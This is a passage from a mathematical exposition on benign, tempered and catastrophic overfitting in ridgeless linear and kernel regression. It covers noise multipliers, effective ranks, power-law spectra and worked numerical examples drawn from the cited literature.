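$$y_i^{s}=\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,\theta_i^*+\frac{\omega}{\sqrt n}\,g_i,$$

where $\theta_i^*=v_i\cdot\theta^*$ and the $g_i$ are independent standard normals. Ridge regression with penalty κ estimates each coefficient separately, as $\hat\theta_i=\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,y_i^s/(\lambda_i+\kappa)$. Its expected contribution to the excess risk is

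$$\lambda_i\theta_i^{*2}\left(\frac{\kappa}{\lambda_i+\kappa}\right)^2+\frac{\omega^2}{n}\,L_i^2 .$$

The key choice is the noise level. Cheng and Montanari set ω² equal to the whole test error E, rather than σ² alone. Roughly speaking, when the fit estimates one direction, its errors in all the others act as additional label noise. (They warn that simply rewriting the original regression in this form does not explain why the two problems match.) Adding σ² to the sum over directions gives an equation with E on both sides:

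$$E=\sigma^2+\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i^{*2}\left(\frac{\kappa}{\lambda_i+\kappa}\right)^2+\frac En\sum_iL_i^2 .$$

Solving for E gives the general formula:

$$E\approx\frac{\sigma^2+\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i^{*2}\left(\dfrac{\kappa}{\lambda_i+\kappa}\right)^2}{1-\dfrac1n\sum_i\left(\dfrac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}\right)^2}.$$

The numerator contains the label noise and the signal that shrinkage removes. Dividing by the denominator multiplies both by $M=1/(1-\frac1n\sum_iL_i^2)$, which is at least 1. With no signal, the test error is Mσ², so M is the noise multiplier. The variance is then (M − 1)σ².

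When Σ = I and γ > 1, M = γ/(γ − 1) and the formula reproduces the isotropic excess risk. When p < n and δ approaches zero, κ goes to zero, every learnability goes to 1 and M goes to 1/(1 − γ), which is the ordinary least squares result. The formula also matches the general bias formula of Hastie and colleagues. Their printed variance formula for a general spectrum seems to be missing a factor of $c_0$ that appears in their worked example with latent variables.

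### Two tails with the same total variance

Solving for κ in the running example gives the following values. The last column is the fraction of the leading signal's energy, $\sum_{i\le10}\lambda_i\theta_i^{*2}$, that ends up in the excess risk. The bottom two rows vary tail B.

| Added to the ten leading directions | κ | Leading learnability | Tail learnability | Noise multiplier M | Leading signal lost |
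|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tail | 0 | 1 | – | 1.11 | 0 |
| Tail A: 10,000 of variance 0.001 | 0.109 | 0.90 | 0.009 | 1.10 | 1.1% |
| Tail B: 100 of variance 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 11.1 | 0.1% |
| Tail B with penalty δ = 10 | 0.179 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 1.25 | 2.9% |
| 10,000 of variance 0.1 | 9.99 | 0.09 | 0.010 | 1.01 | 84% |

With tail A, the model has 10,010 parameters and fits all 100 noisy labels exactly, yet it predicts about as well as ordinary least squares on the ten leading directions. Its variance is slightly lower, 0.098σ² against 0.111σ², because the tail shrinks the leading coefficients, but this shrinkage also removes 1.1% of the signal energy.

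Tail B has the same total variance as tail A but fails because the fit learns its directions too well. The 90 units of learnability left over from the head are spread over only 100 directions, so each gets 0.90. The noise multiplier depends on the sum of the *squares* of the learnabilities, which is larger when the same total is spread over fewer directions. One unit adds 0.009 to that sum when spread over 110 directions, as in tail A, but 0.90 when spread over about 1.1, as in tail B. With tail B, the sum reaches 91 out of a possible 100, so the multiplier's denominator is only 0.09.

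All 110 eigenvalues are far above κ = 0.011, so the fit treats every direction as a leading one, and tail B does not count as a tail when the boundary is set at κ. The model has 110 parameters and 100 samples, which puts it close to the interpolation threshold. If all 110 directions had equal variance, the formula would give almost the same multiplier, 11.0. The multiplier is large because $XX^T$ has small eigenvalues, which also cause the peak at p = n.

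Tail B increases the variance in the leading directions as well as in the tail. The tail directions contribute 9.0σ² and the ten leading directions contribute 1.1σ², compared with 0.09σ² from the leading directions under tail A. So although the fit with tail B loses almost none of the leading signal, less shrinkage does not make its leading coefficients more accurate. An explicit penalty of δ = 10, equal to the total tail variance, corrects most of this and reduces the multiplier to 1.25.

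A wide tail can also have too much variance. In the last row, the tail has as many directions as tail A, but each has a hundred times the variance. The noise does almost no harm, with a multiplier of 1.01. But the effective ridge κ rises to about 10, which is above the ten large eigenvalues, so the fit no longer treats any direction as leading and recovers only 9% of each coefficient in those ten directions. The total variance of a wide tail sets the strength of the ridge penalty, and the number of tail directions relative to n determines how closely the tail acts like a ridge penalty.

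Zhou, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression*, take the general formula as exact and prove that the test error of the interpolating fit is at most M times that of the best ridge fit with δ ≥ 0, where M is the multiplier at δ = 0. Raising δ raises κ, which can only increase the missed signal in the numerator, and the factor in front is never below 1. The best ridge fit's test error is therefore at least the numerator at δ = 0, which is the interpolating fit's error divided by M. The bound does not depend on θ*, so with tail A the interpolating fit's test error is at most 10% higher than the best ridge fit's, wherever the signal lies. With tail B it can be 11 times as high, and it is when the labels are pure noise.

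The same paper considers a version of tail A, called "junk features", with $d_J$ directions of variance $1/d_J$ each. As n grows, the multiplier goes to 1 if the number of leading directions grows more slowly than n and $d_J$ grows faster than n. For an arbitrary spectrum, the corresponding condition depends on the effective ranks of the tail.

### What the formula assumes

The derivation assumes that $z_i^TG_{-i}^{-1}z_i$ is close to a trace and that removing one direction barely changes that trace. Both approximations become more accurate as n grows and are least accurate near the interpolation threshold. For Gaussian inputs of equal variance, we can check the formula against Belkin and colleagues' exact result for the variance of the fit, σ²n/(p − n − 1). With n = 100 and p = 110, the exact value is 11.1σ² and the formula gives 10σ². With p = 10,000, the two agree to about one part in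 ten thousand. The figure of 11 for tail B is therefore probably somewhat low, while the figure for tail A should be accurate.

Gaussian inputs satisfy the trace approximation because their coordinates along the eigenvectors are independent. Real features usually have dependent coordinates, so Zhou et al. and Simon et al. assume that replacing the features with Gaussian ones of the same covariance leaves the expected test error unchanged. They call this assumption Gaussian universality and support it with experiments in which predictions based on it match results on real data.

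Others have proved the formula under explicit conditions:

- Hastie and colleagues allow non-Gaussian inputs but require independent coordinates after rescaling, eigenvalues bounded above and away from zero, and a ratio p/n that is bounded and not close to 1. Their error bound is additive, of order $n^{-1/7}$, so it says little when the excess risk itself is very small.
- Cheng and Montanari bound the *relative* error and allow any number of dimensions, including infinitely many. The rescaled inputs must have independent sub-Gaussian coordinates or satisfy a related concentration property. For interpolation, the theorem also needs the smallest nonzero sample eigenvalue to be not too small compared with κ.
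- Misiakiewicz and Saeed weaken the conditions on the features. Quadratic forms in the leading features must still concentrate, but less tightly, and the tail need only make its part of $XX^T$ close to $SI$.

The relaxation by Misiakiewicz and Saeed matters for *kernel regression*, which is linear regression on a large or infinite set of features defined by a similarity function between inputs. These features cannot be independent because they are all functions of the same few inputs. For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions and a similarity that depends only on the angle between them, the formula's relative error is at most of order $d^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. Their result covers interpolation, provided the tail keeps enough total variance to act as a penalty. It also covers any target function of finite variance, whereas Cheng and Montanari need the signal to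 decay fast enough along the low-variance directions.

Some condition on the features is necessary. Misiakiewicz and Saeed point out that one can easily construct kernels whose test error does not settle near a fixed value at any sample size. In a simpler example, the approximation fails because the training inputs have very different lengths in the tail. The tail part of $XX^T$ is then nearly diagonal but not close to a multiple of the identity, so the penalty differs between samples. Tsigler and Bartlett's upper bounds do not require independent coordinates, but they do require control of the eigenvalues of the tail part. When the tail has to supply the penalty, Tsigler and Bartlett get this control by assuming that no training input is much shorter in the tail than is typical.

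More recent work examines when Gaussian replacement fails. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) studies random nonlinear features that break it, and proves a conditional version that restores the predictions for training and test error. The proof does not extend to exact interpolation, because an earlier argument for that case needs lighter-tailed features. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) treats a broader class of fitting methods and, for ridge regression, checks its equations against the classical random-matrix derivation. Where the approximation holds, *The φ Curve* (2025) derives similar formulas for the norm of the fitted coefficients, under an extra technical assumption. The interpolating version has become a routine tool for Gaussian inputs, and *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for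 Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) uses it as one step of a longer calculation.

The formula describes the error on a typical training set and can badly understate it on an unlucky one. *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile* (2026) shows that, even with equal-variance inputs, an occasional sample eigenvalue very close to zero gives the error of the minimum-norm fit a heavy upper tail. Lower bounds in the same paper show that every method that fits the labels exactly has this problem, but adding a positive ridge penalty avoids it.

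## For which spectra does fitting the noise do little harm?

Tails A and B have the same total variance, yet fitting the noise costs about 0.1σ² with one and 10σ² with the other. Bartlett and colleagues prove a theorem that separates such cases for any spectrum and any sample size. It uses the effective rank $r_k$ and a second one, $R_k$. With $S_k=\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i$ for the total variance beyond direction k, these are

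$$r_k=\frac{S_k}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{S_k^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

Both $r_k$ and $R_k$ measure the effective number of directions in the tail. If the tail has $m$ directions of equal variance, both equal $m$. In general, $r_k\le R_k\le r_k^2$.

### The benign overfitting theorem

Let k* be the smallest k for which $r_k\ge bn$, where b > 1 is a constant. If k* is less than a certain fraction of n, then with high probability the variance satisfies

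$$\frac{\sigma^2}{c}\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right)\;\le\;\text{variance}\;\le\;c\,\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right).$$

If k* is larger than that, or if no k qualifies, the expected excess risk is at least σ²/c, and more data will not help unless k*/n falls. The constants depend on the distribution of the rescaled inputs but not on n or the spectrum.

The first term, about σ²k*/n, is the usual least-squares error from estimating k* coefficients from n samples. The second, σ²n/R_k, is the error that noise fitted in the tail directions adds to predictions on new inputs.

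For tail A, if b is at most 100, then k* = 10 and the two terms are 0.10 and 0.01. Their sum is close to the 0.098 that the general formula gave. For tail B, r_k never exceeds n = 100, so no k qualifies and only the lower bound applies.

We use two ranks because a single large eigenvalue can lower r_k much more than R_k. If we add one direction of variance 0.1 to tail A, r_10 drops from 10,000 to 101, while R_10 only falls to about 5,100. The drop in r_10 shows that the new direction doesn't belong in the tail. Moving it to the head restores r_11 to 10,000 and changes the sum of the two terms from 0.1196 to 0.1200, so the exact position of the boundary has little effect on the sum.

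The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, which makes it hard to apply to a given data set. Zhou and colleagues remove them by starting from the general formula for test error and treating it as exact. At δ = 0 the learnabilities sum to n, so the noise multiplier M satisfies

$$\frac1M=1-\frac1n\sum_iL_i^2=\frac1n\sum_iL_i(1-L_i).$$

Now drop the first k terms. The remaining learnabilities still sum to at least n − k, and none exceeds $L_{k+1}$. Since $n=\sum_iL_i\ge(k+r_k)L_{k+1}$, we also know that $L_{k+1}\le n/(k+r_k)$. Therefore, whenever k < n and k + r_k > n,

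$$M\le\left(1-\frac kn\right)^{-1}\left(1-\frac n{k+r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

For tail A this gives 1.12, while the actual value is 1.10. For equal variances, k = 0 gives γ/(γ − 1), which is exact. Zhou and colleagues also prove a converse. If k is the first index at which k + r_k reaches n, then M tends to 1 if and only if k/n and n/R_k both tend to zero.

### Where the two terms come from

The proof in Bartlett and colleagues splits the variance into one contribution per direction. With $G$ and $G_{-i}$ defined as earlier and δ = 0, direction i contributes

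$$V_i=\sigma^2\,\frac{\lambda_i^2\,z_i^TG_{-i}^{-2}z_i}{(1+\lambda_i\,z_i^TG_{-i}^{-1}z_i)^2}.$$

For a leading direction, dropping the 1 from the denominator gives an upper bound in which $\lambda_i$ cancels. By the concentration lemma, every eigenvalue of the tail part is within a constant factor of S_k once r_k ≥ bn. The numerator is then at most of order n/S_k² and the denominator at least of order (n/S_k)², so each leading direction adds at most a constant times σ²/n to the error, however large its variance.

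In the tail, a simpler bound is enough. The smallest eigenvalue of $G$ is at least of order $S_k$, so direction $i$ adds at most about $\sigma^2 n\lambda_i^2/S_k^2$ to the error from noise. Summing these bounds over the tail gives $\sigma^2 n/R_k$.

The matching lower bound starts from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives

$$\frac{z_i^TG_{-i}^{-2}z_i}{(z_i^TG_{-i}^{-1}z_i)^2}\ge\frac1{\|z_i\|^2}\approx\frac1n.$$

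Putting the 1 back in the denominator, Bartlett and colleagues find that for any k up to a fixed fraction of n, with high probability,

$$V_i\ge\frac{\sigma^2}{cn}\left(1+\frac{S_k+n\lambda_{k+1}}{n\lambda_i}\right)^{-2}.$$

Apart from the constant, this is the familiar σ²L_i²/n, with S_k/n + λ_{k+1} in place of κ. There may be infinitely many directions, so we can't require all these bounds to hold at once. Instead, we can use a lemma to bound the sum directly. If each of a set of non-negative random variables exceeds its own threshold with probability at least 1 − q, their sum exceeds half the sum of the thresholds with probability at least 1 − 2q, even if the variables are dependent.

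Suppose now that r_k < bn. Then S_k < bnλ_{k+1}, so the bracket is at most 2 + b for each of the first k + 1 directions, and together these directions contribute at least a constant times σ²(k + 1)/n to the variance. If r_k < bn still holds when k is a fixed fraction of n, the variance is at least a constant times σ², so overfitting can't be benign.

### Heavier tails and correlated noise

The proof uses independence to treat $z_i$ as independent of $G_{-i}$, and light-tailed inputs to control the eigenvalues. *Benign overfitting without concentration* (Shang, 2021) replaces the light-tail assumption on the inputs with a small-ball assumption. Roughly, the inputs must not be close to zero too often along any direction, but they may occasionally be very large. This gives a sufficient condition for benign overfitting but no matching lower bound, and the noise must still have light tails.

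Errors in economic data often persist over time or move together within a school or region, and an interpolating model fits all of them. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Prediction Risk and Estimation Risk of the Ridgeless Least Squares Estimator*, allow the n noise terms to have any covariance matrix Ω, as long as the noise is independent of the inputs. They find that the expected variance keeps its earlier formula, with the average noise variance, tr(Ω)/n, in place of σ². Correlations in the noise don't affect the expected variance because Lee and Lee assume that rotating the n samples leaves the distribution of $X$ unchanged, as it does for independent Gaussian inputs. Any pattern in the noise is then randomly oriented relative to the sample directions that the fit amplifies.

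In simulations with n = 500 and p = 1,000, noise processes with different persistence but the same average variance gave the same expected variance. Lee and Lee also used census data to predict average log wages for 1,415 groups of workers, using 209 to 2,182 regressors. They added artificial noise to the training labels and varied how much of it the members of a cluster shared. The test error curves almost coincided, especially for p > n.

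This extension is useful, but it doesn't cover time series whose inputs are also correlated over time, because the rotation assumption then fails. Lee and Lee expect the result to hold approximately without that assumption but leave this open. They also cite work by Chinot and Lerasle that allows arbitrary errors, even adversarial ones. Its bound on the excess risk is never smaller than the mean squared noise, so it can't establish benign overfitting.

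### Flat enough to spread the noise, small enough to spare the signal

The excess risk vanishes only if the bias vanishes too, so Bartlett and colleagues call a spectrum benign if r_0/n tends to zero along with k*/n and n/R_{k*}. If we scale the inputs so that λ_1 = 1, r_0 is their total variance. The tail must then have far more than n effective directions but a total variance far below n.

If every variance is 1, the spectrum cannot be benign, because the total variance, p, would have to be both much larger and much smaller than n. If the variances instead decay slowly, with λ_i = i^(−a) for i up to p and 0 < a < 1, the spectrum is benign exactly when p grows faster than n but slower than $n^{1/(1-a)}$. For a = ½, p must grow faster than n but slower than n².

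The conditions are much harder to meet when the spectrum is infinite and does not change with n. The eigenvalues must fall faster than 1/i to have a finite sum, but slowly enough that r_k grows faster than k. Among spectra of the form $i^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(i+1)$, only those with α = 1 and β > 1 are benign. If α > 1, the tail sum is so small that r_k is at most proportional to k, which makes k* proportional to n. If α < 1, or α = 1 and β ≤ 1, the total variance is infinite.

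Even the benign members of this family improve very slowly. For α = 1, the integral approximations are

$$r_k\approx\frac{k\ln k}{\beta-1},\qquad R_k\approx\frac{k\ln^2k}{(\beta-1)^2}.$$

Then k* is of order n/ln n, and both terms of the variance are of order 1/ln n. Increasing the sample size from a thousand to a million only halves them.

Better rates are possible if the spectrum may change with n. Bartlett and colleagues show that the power law $i^{-(1+\alpha_n)}$ is benign when α_n tends to zero more slowly than 1/n. Their rate for the excess risk is α_n + 1/(nα_n), which is minimised at α_n = 1/√n, giving a rate of order 1/√n.

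A more natural example is a fast-decaying spectrum with a small flat floor, as one would get by adding a little independent noise to every input. Let

$$\lambda_i=e^{-i/\tau}+\frac Fp\quad\text{for } i\le p,$$

so that the floor has total variance F. This spectrum is benign if and only if p grows faster than n and F grows more slowly than n without being exponentially small in n. The lower limit on F comes from the head. Directions count as leading until $e^{-i/\tau}$ drops to about F/n, which takes about τ ln(n/F) of them. If F shrinks exponentially in n, that number is proportional to n.

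The general formula shows both ways of failing. Here n = 100, p = 10,000 and τ = 5.

| Total floor variance F | κ | Learnability of the first direction | Noise multiplier M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 0.08 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 1.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 1.38 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.00 | 2.4 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.00 | 13 |
| No floor | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.00 | 20 |

With F = 1,000, the noise is harmless but the fit loses nearly all the signal. The fit keeps the signal when F = 10⁻⁸, but the noise then makes its predictions useless. Both kinds of error are moderate between F = 0.1 and F = 10. The range of F that keeps both errors moderate is wide in absolute terms and widens as n grows. With p = n² and F = 1, Bartlett and colleagues' bound gives an excess risk of order (ln n)/n, which is far smaller than 1/ln n.

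### Does the benign case depend on changing the problem?

In most of these examples, p or the spectrum changes as n grows. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) object in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* that real tasks have a fixed input dimension, so the realistic limit is n → ∞ with everything else held constant. In that limit, benign overfitting requires the very particular decay rate above, and they know of no standard kernel that has that rate in finite dimension.

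This seems right in the limit of infinite data, but the bounds above apply at a single n. Consider 100 independent inputs, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a kernel that depends only on the dot product between two input vectors. Its eigenvectors correspond to products of distinct inputs, and all products of the same number of inputs share one eigenvalue. These products include one constant, 100 single inputs, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

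With n = 1,000, we can take the constant and the single inputs as the head, so k = 101. If every eigenvalue beyond the head is positive and the products keep this order, the tail has R_k of at least 4,950. Another bound from Zhou and colleagues,

$$M\le\left(1-\frac kn\right)^{-2}\left(1-\frac n{R_k}\right)^{-1},$$

then gives M ≤ 1.55. This guarantee disappears as n approaches 4,950 and the pairs can no longer absorb the noise. It returns when n is well above the number of pairs and well below the number of triples. Zhou and colleagues use the same argument to recover test error curves with several descents.

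M compares interpolation only with the best ridge fit, so a model can have M close to 1 and still predict badly, as with F = 1,000 in the table. The bound isolates the harm from overfitting, even for targets that no linear combination of the features can represent. When the best ridge fit's test error approaches σ², the ratio of the interpolating fit's test error to the best ridge fit's approaches M.

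### Power laws and the factor α

For a fixed spectrum that decays a little too fast, Bartlett and colleagues show only that overfitting isn't benign. Mallinar and colleagues distinguish *tempered* overfitting, where the test error settles at a finite value above σ², from *catastrophic* overfitting, where it grows without limit. For λ_i = i^(−α) with α > 1, they find that the minimum-norm fit is tempered and its test error tends to ασ².

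The derivation starts from the equation for κ at δ = 0. Since the terms fall smoothly with i, an integral approximates the sum with an error of at most 1:

$$n=\sum_{i\ge1}\frac1{1+\kappa i^\alpha}\approx\int_0^\infty\frac{di}{1+\kappa i^\alpha}=\kappa^{-1/\alpha}J_1,\qquad J_1=\int_0^\infty\frac{dx}{1+x^\alpha}.$$

So κ ≈ (J_1/n)^α, which tends to zero. Every fixed direction eventually has learnability 1, and the missed signal vanishes as long as the target has finite variance and no part of it lies in directions of zero variance. That leaves only the noise, multiplied by M. The sum of squared learnabilities is

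$$\sum_iL_i^2\approx\kappa^{-1/\alpha}J_2,\qquad J_2=\int_0^\infty\frac{dx}{(1+x^\alpha)^2}.$$

Mallinar and colleagues evaluate both integrals explicitly and suspect that a simpler route exists, because the complicated terms cancel. Integration by parts is one:

$$J_1=\int_0^\infty\frac{\alpha x^\alpha}{(1+x^\alpha)^2}\,dx=\alpha(J_1-J_2)\quad\Rightarrow\quad J_2=\left(1-\frac1\alpha\right)J_1 .$$

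Hence $\frac1n\sum_iL_i^2\to1-1/\alpha$ and M → α. The excess risk tends to (α − 1)σ², so even with unlimited data it is half the noise variance for a spectrum decaying as i^(−1.5) and equal to the noise variance for one decaying as i^(−2).

Mallinar and colleagues checked the result on Gaussian features with 10,000 directions and σ² = 1. By n = 1,024, the measured test error was close to α across the exponents they tried.

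For exponential decay, λ_i = e^(−i/τ), the corresponding integral gives M ≈ n/τ. This gives the 20 in the last row of the table, which would get worse with more data. Mallinar and colleagues prove that any decay at least as fast as i^(−log i) is catastrophic, and conjecture that any decay faster than every power law is too.

Zhou and colleagues turn this into a test based on the effective rank. For a fixed spectrum with infinitely many nonzero eigenvalues, they look at the limit of k/r_k:

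| Spectrum | Limit of k/r_k | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| i^(−1) log^(−β) i, β > 1 | 0 | Benign |
| i^(−α), α > 1 | α − 1 | Tempered |
| e^(−i) | ∞ | Catastrophic |

Two standard kernels fall on opposite sides of the last boundary. The Laplace kernel, $e^{-\|x-x'\|/w}$, has eigenvalues that decay as $i^{-(d+1)/d}$ for inputs in $d$ dimensions, so its predicted excess risk is $\sigma^2/d$. The Gaussian kernel, $e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/w^2}$, has eigenvalues that decay roughly as $e^{-i^{2/d}}$, which makes overfitting catastrophic. Mallinar and colleagues trained both on pure noise, with inputs drawn from a sphere. As the sample size grew, the Laplace kernel's error levelled off at a value roughly proportional to $1/d$, while the Gaussian kernel's error diverged.

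High dimension can delay the divergence until the sample size is very large, though. On a 1,000-dimensional sphere, the Gaussian kernel showed no sign of it with a million samples. At realistic sample sizes, that kernel would not look catastrophic.

A fixed ridge penalty δ > 0 makes all of these spectra benign. Because the penalty keeps κ at or above δ/n and the eigenvalues fall faster than 1/i, the number of directions with substantial learnability grows more slowly than n. Mallinar and colleagues describe how to get the same effect while still interpolating, by adding a constant to each input's similarity with itself but not to its similarity with other inputs. The fitted function then has a spike at each training input, which matches the noisy label without affecting predictions elsewhere.

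All these kernel results replace the kernel's features with Gaussian ones, an assumption that is less secure than the agreement with experiments might suggest. Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum*, prove tempered and catastrophic overfitting for sub-Gaussian features, using new bounds on the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. They find that independence between the features is important for guaranteeing the tempered case. Real kernels lack that independence, so a power-law spectrum alone doesn't guarantee tempered overfitting, although experiments support that prediction for the Laplace kernel.

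### Is a small norm the explanation?

The theorem concerns one particular interpolator, and training algorithms may stop at a slightly different one. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, address this for Gaussian data by bounding the test error of every interpolator up to a given length at once. If the first k directions form the head, then with high probability every interpolating θ with ‖θ‖ ≤ B has

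$$\text{test error}\le(1+\text{small})\,\frac{B^2S_k}{n},$$

provided B ≥ ‖θ*‖. The correction is small when k/n is small and r_k is large.

To use the bound, we need to know how long an interpolator has to be. Fitting noise through the tail takes coefficients of squared length about nσ²/S_k, because each training input has squared length about S_k there. Substituting this for B² cancels both n and S_k and leaves σ². Including the signal, Koehler and colleagues obtain

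$$\text{test error}\le(1+\text{small})\left(\sigma+\|\theta^*\|\sqrt{\frac{S_k}n}\right)^2 .$$

This tends to σ² if k/n, n/R_k and ‖θ*‖²S_k/n all tend to zero. These conditions are slightly weaker than those of Bartlett and colleagues, since only the tail's variance has to be small compared with n. The argument also covers interpolators slightly longer than B. Allowing an extra 10% raises the main bound by 21%.

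The bound is loose as a numerical estimate. With tail A and ‖θ*‖ = σ = 1, its main term is 1.73, whereas the general formula gives about 1.11 for a signal in the leading directions. The correction is worse, because with the proven constant of 66, the bound applies only with at least 4,356 samples per leading direction.

The small-norm explanation also doesn't extend to the tempered case. *Near-Interpolators* (Wang, Sonthalia and Hu, 2024) studies power-law spectra and fits whose training error stays at a fixed level below σ² as n and p grow together. The squared norm of these fits grows at least as fast as n^α. Multiplying it by the total variance and dividing by n gives a bound on test error that grows at least as fast as n^(α−1), even though the actual test error stays finite. A small norm can therefore explain benign overfitting with Gaussian inputs, but explaining why fitting the noise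 does only limited harm under power-law spectra requires the spectrum itself or another data-dependent bound.

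## How does the result depend on where the signal lies in the spectrum?

The effective ranks, which do not depend on θ*, determine how much harm the fitted noise does. Prediction accuracy also depends on how much of the signal the fit recovers. A wide tail has a drawback here, because the fit recovers almost none of any signal that lies in the tail.

The coefficient of $\theta^*$ along eigenvector $v_i$ is $\theta_i^*=v_i\cdot\theta^*$, and we call $\lambda_i\theta_i^{*2}$ the signal energy in that direction. The energies add up to the variance of the noiseless labels, which is also the excess risk of predicting zero for every input.

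### What the fit loses in the head and in the tail

Tsigler and Bartlett bound the bias by a constant times

$$\left(\frac{\delta+S_k}{n}\right)^2\sum_{i\le k}\frac{\theta_i^{*2}}{\lambda_i}\;+\;\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\theta_i^{*2}.$$

The second term is all the signal energy in the tail. The first comes from shrinkage in the head. The effective ridge κ is about $(\delta+S_k)/n$, so the fit shrinks each leading coefficient by a fraction of about $\kappa/\lambda_i$. Squaring the resulting error and weighting it by $\lambda_i$ gives $\kappa^2\theta_i^{*2}/\lambda_i$. The share of signal energy lost in each leading direction is therefore about $(\kappa/\lambda_i)^2$, so the fit recovers signal best in the directions of largest variance.

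The bound holds with high probability if k is at most a certain fraction of n and the eigenvalues of the tail part of $XX^T$, after adding δ to each, are within a constant factor of each other. A lower bound of the same form holds on average when the coefficients have random signs and the rescaled input coordinates are exchangeable (reordering them leaves their distribution unchanged). A better bound would therefore require knowledge of how the coefficients' signs relate to the inputs.

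These statements come from the 2023 journal version. The 2020 preprint by Tsigler and Bartlett gives this form of the bound only for δ ≥ 0, while the journal version also allows penalties down to a fixed fraction of −S_k.

For tail A (ten leading directions of variance 1 and 10,000 tail directions of variance 0.001, with n = 100), the expression is 0.01 for one unit of signal energy in the head and 1 for one unit in the tail. The general formula for test error, which has no unknown constant, gives 0.011 and 1.08. About 98% of the tail signal remains unrecovered and acts like label noise on the rest of the fit, so the noise multiplier of 1.10 applies to it and raises the error above 1.

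If the whole signal lies in tail A, the interpolating fit is worse than predicting zero at every noise level. Without label noise, the fit does as well as predicting zero when a little over 7% of the signal energy lies in the head. When the signal energy equals σ², this share rises to about 17%.

By contrast, with tail B (100 directions of variance 0.1), the fit loses only 11% of the signal energy in that tail, but its variance is 10σ². Directions can absorb noise harmlessly only if the fit barely learns them, so it also learns little of any signal there.

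Rescaling the features can move a signal into the head, as in an example from Tsigler and Bartlett. They fit 60 noisy samples of cos(3x) with the 2,000 features cos(x), cos(2x), ..., cos(2000x). All features have equal variance, so each has a learnability of 60/2,000, or 3%, and the fitted curve is close to zero between the training points. Dividing the m-th feature by m leaves the available functions unchanged, but the variances now fall as 1/m². By the general formula, the learnability of cos(3x) rises to 99%. Tsigler and Bartlett call this fit benign, but a spectrum that decays as 1/m² has a noise multiplier of about 2, which makes the overfitting tempered.

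### Coefficients spread evenly over the eigenvectors

Hastie and colleagues compare two placements of the signal. In one, θ* has no special relation to Σ, as when it points in a uniformly random direction. Each squared coefficient is then r²/p on average, where r = ‖θ*‖. At δ = 0, the general formula gives

$$\text{bias}=M\,\frac{r^2}{p}\sum_i\lambda_i\left(\frac{\kappa}{\lambda_i+\kappa}\right)^2=M\,\frac{r^2\kappa}{p}\sum_iL_i(1-L_i)=r^2\,\frac{\kappa}{\gamma}.$$

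The noise multiplier cancels in the last step because $\sum_iL_i(1-L_i)=n/M$. With equal variances, κ = γ − 1 and we recover the isotropic bias, r²(1 − 1/γ). For tail A, the signal energy is split equally between the head and the tail, and the fit loses 54% of it.

Hastie and colleagues find that the error behaves much as in the isotropic case, and a positive ridge penalty always helps if there is label noise. The best penalty is δ = σ²p/r² for any spectrum, because ridge regression with this penalty gives the posterior mean of the coefficients if they are independent Gaussians with variance r²/p. Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted $\ell_2$ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, also show that with this penalty, and r held fixed, test error rises with p/n for any spectrum bounded above and away from zero, so more parameters do not help here.

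### Many features that measure the same hidden variables

In the second case, the signal lies entirely in the leading directions. Hastie and colleagues' *latent space model* has d hidden variables z, independent with variance 1, which determine both the label and the p observed features:

$$y=a\cdot z+\xi,\qquad x_j=w_j\cdot z+u_j .$$

Here ξ is label noise with variance $\sigma_\xi^2$, and each $u_j$ is independent measurement noise with variance 1. The vectors $w_j$ have length 1 and cover the d hidden dimensions evenly. The feature covariance then has d eigenvalues equal to 1 + p/d and p − d eigenvalues equal to 1, and θ* lies in the span of the d leading eigenvectors.

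In the latent space model, a new feature adds another noisy measurement of the same d variables, whereas in the isotropic model it adds another unknown coefficient. Averaging over many features cancels the measurement noise, so the leading eigenvalues grow with p while the tail eigenvalues stay at 1. As p rises, the features also determine the label more closely, and the error of the best linear predictor falls. This error is $\sigma_\xi^2+\|a\|^2d/(p+d)$, and it plays the role of σ² in the regression on x.

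The general formula gives the following for n = 400, d = 20, ‖a‖ = 1 and no label noise.

| p | Leading eigenvalues | Error of the best linear predictor | Noise multiplier M | Test error of the minimum-norm fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 26 | 0.038 | 5.0 | 0.195 |
| 800 | 41 | 0.024 | 2.0 | 0.051 |
| 4,000 | 201 | 0.005 | 1.16 | 0.0081 |
| 40,000 | 2,001 | 0.0005 | 1.06 | 0.0031 |
| p → ∞ | ∞ | 0 | 1.05 | 0.0026 |

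Past the interpolation threshold, the error keeps falling as the number of features p grows, and it is lowest in the limit of infinitely many features. Hastie and colleagues' simulations agree with their predicted curves. The error still falls steadily with the best ridge penalty at each p, so the improvement here is more than a recovery from the peak at p = n.

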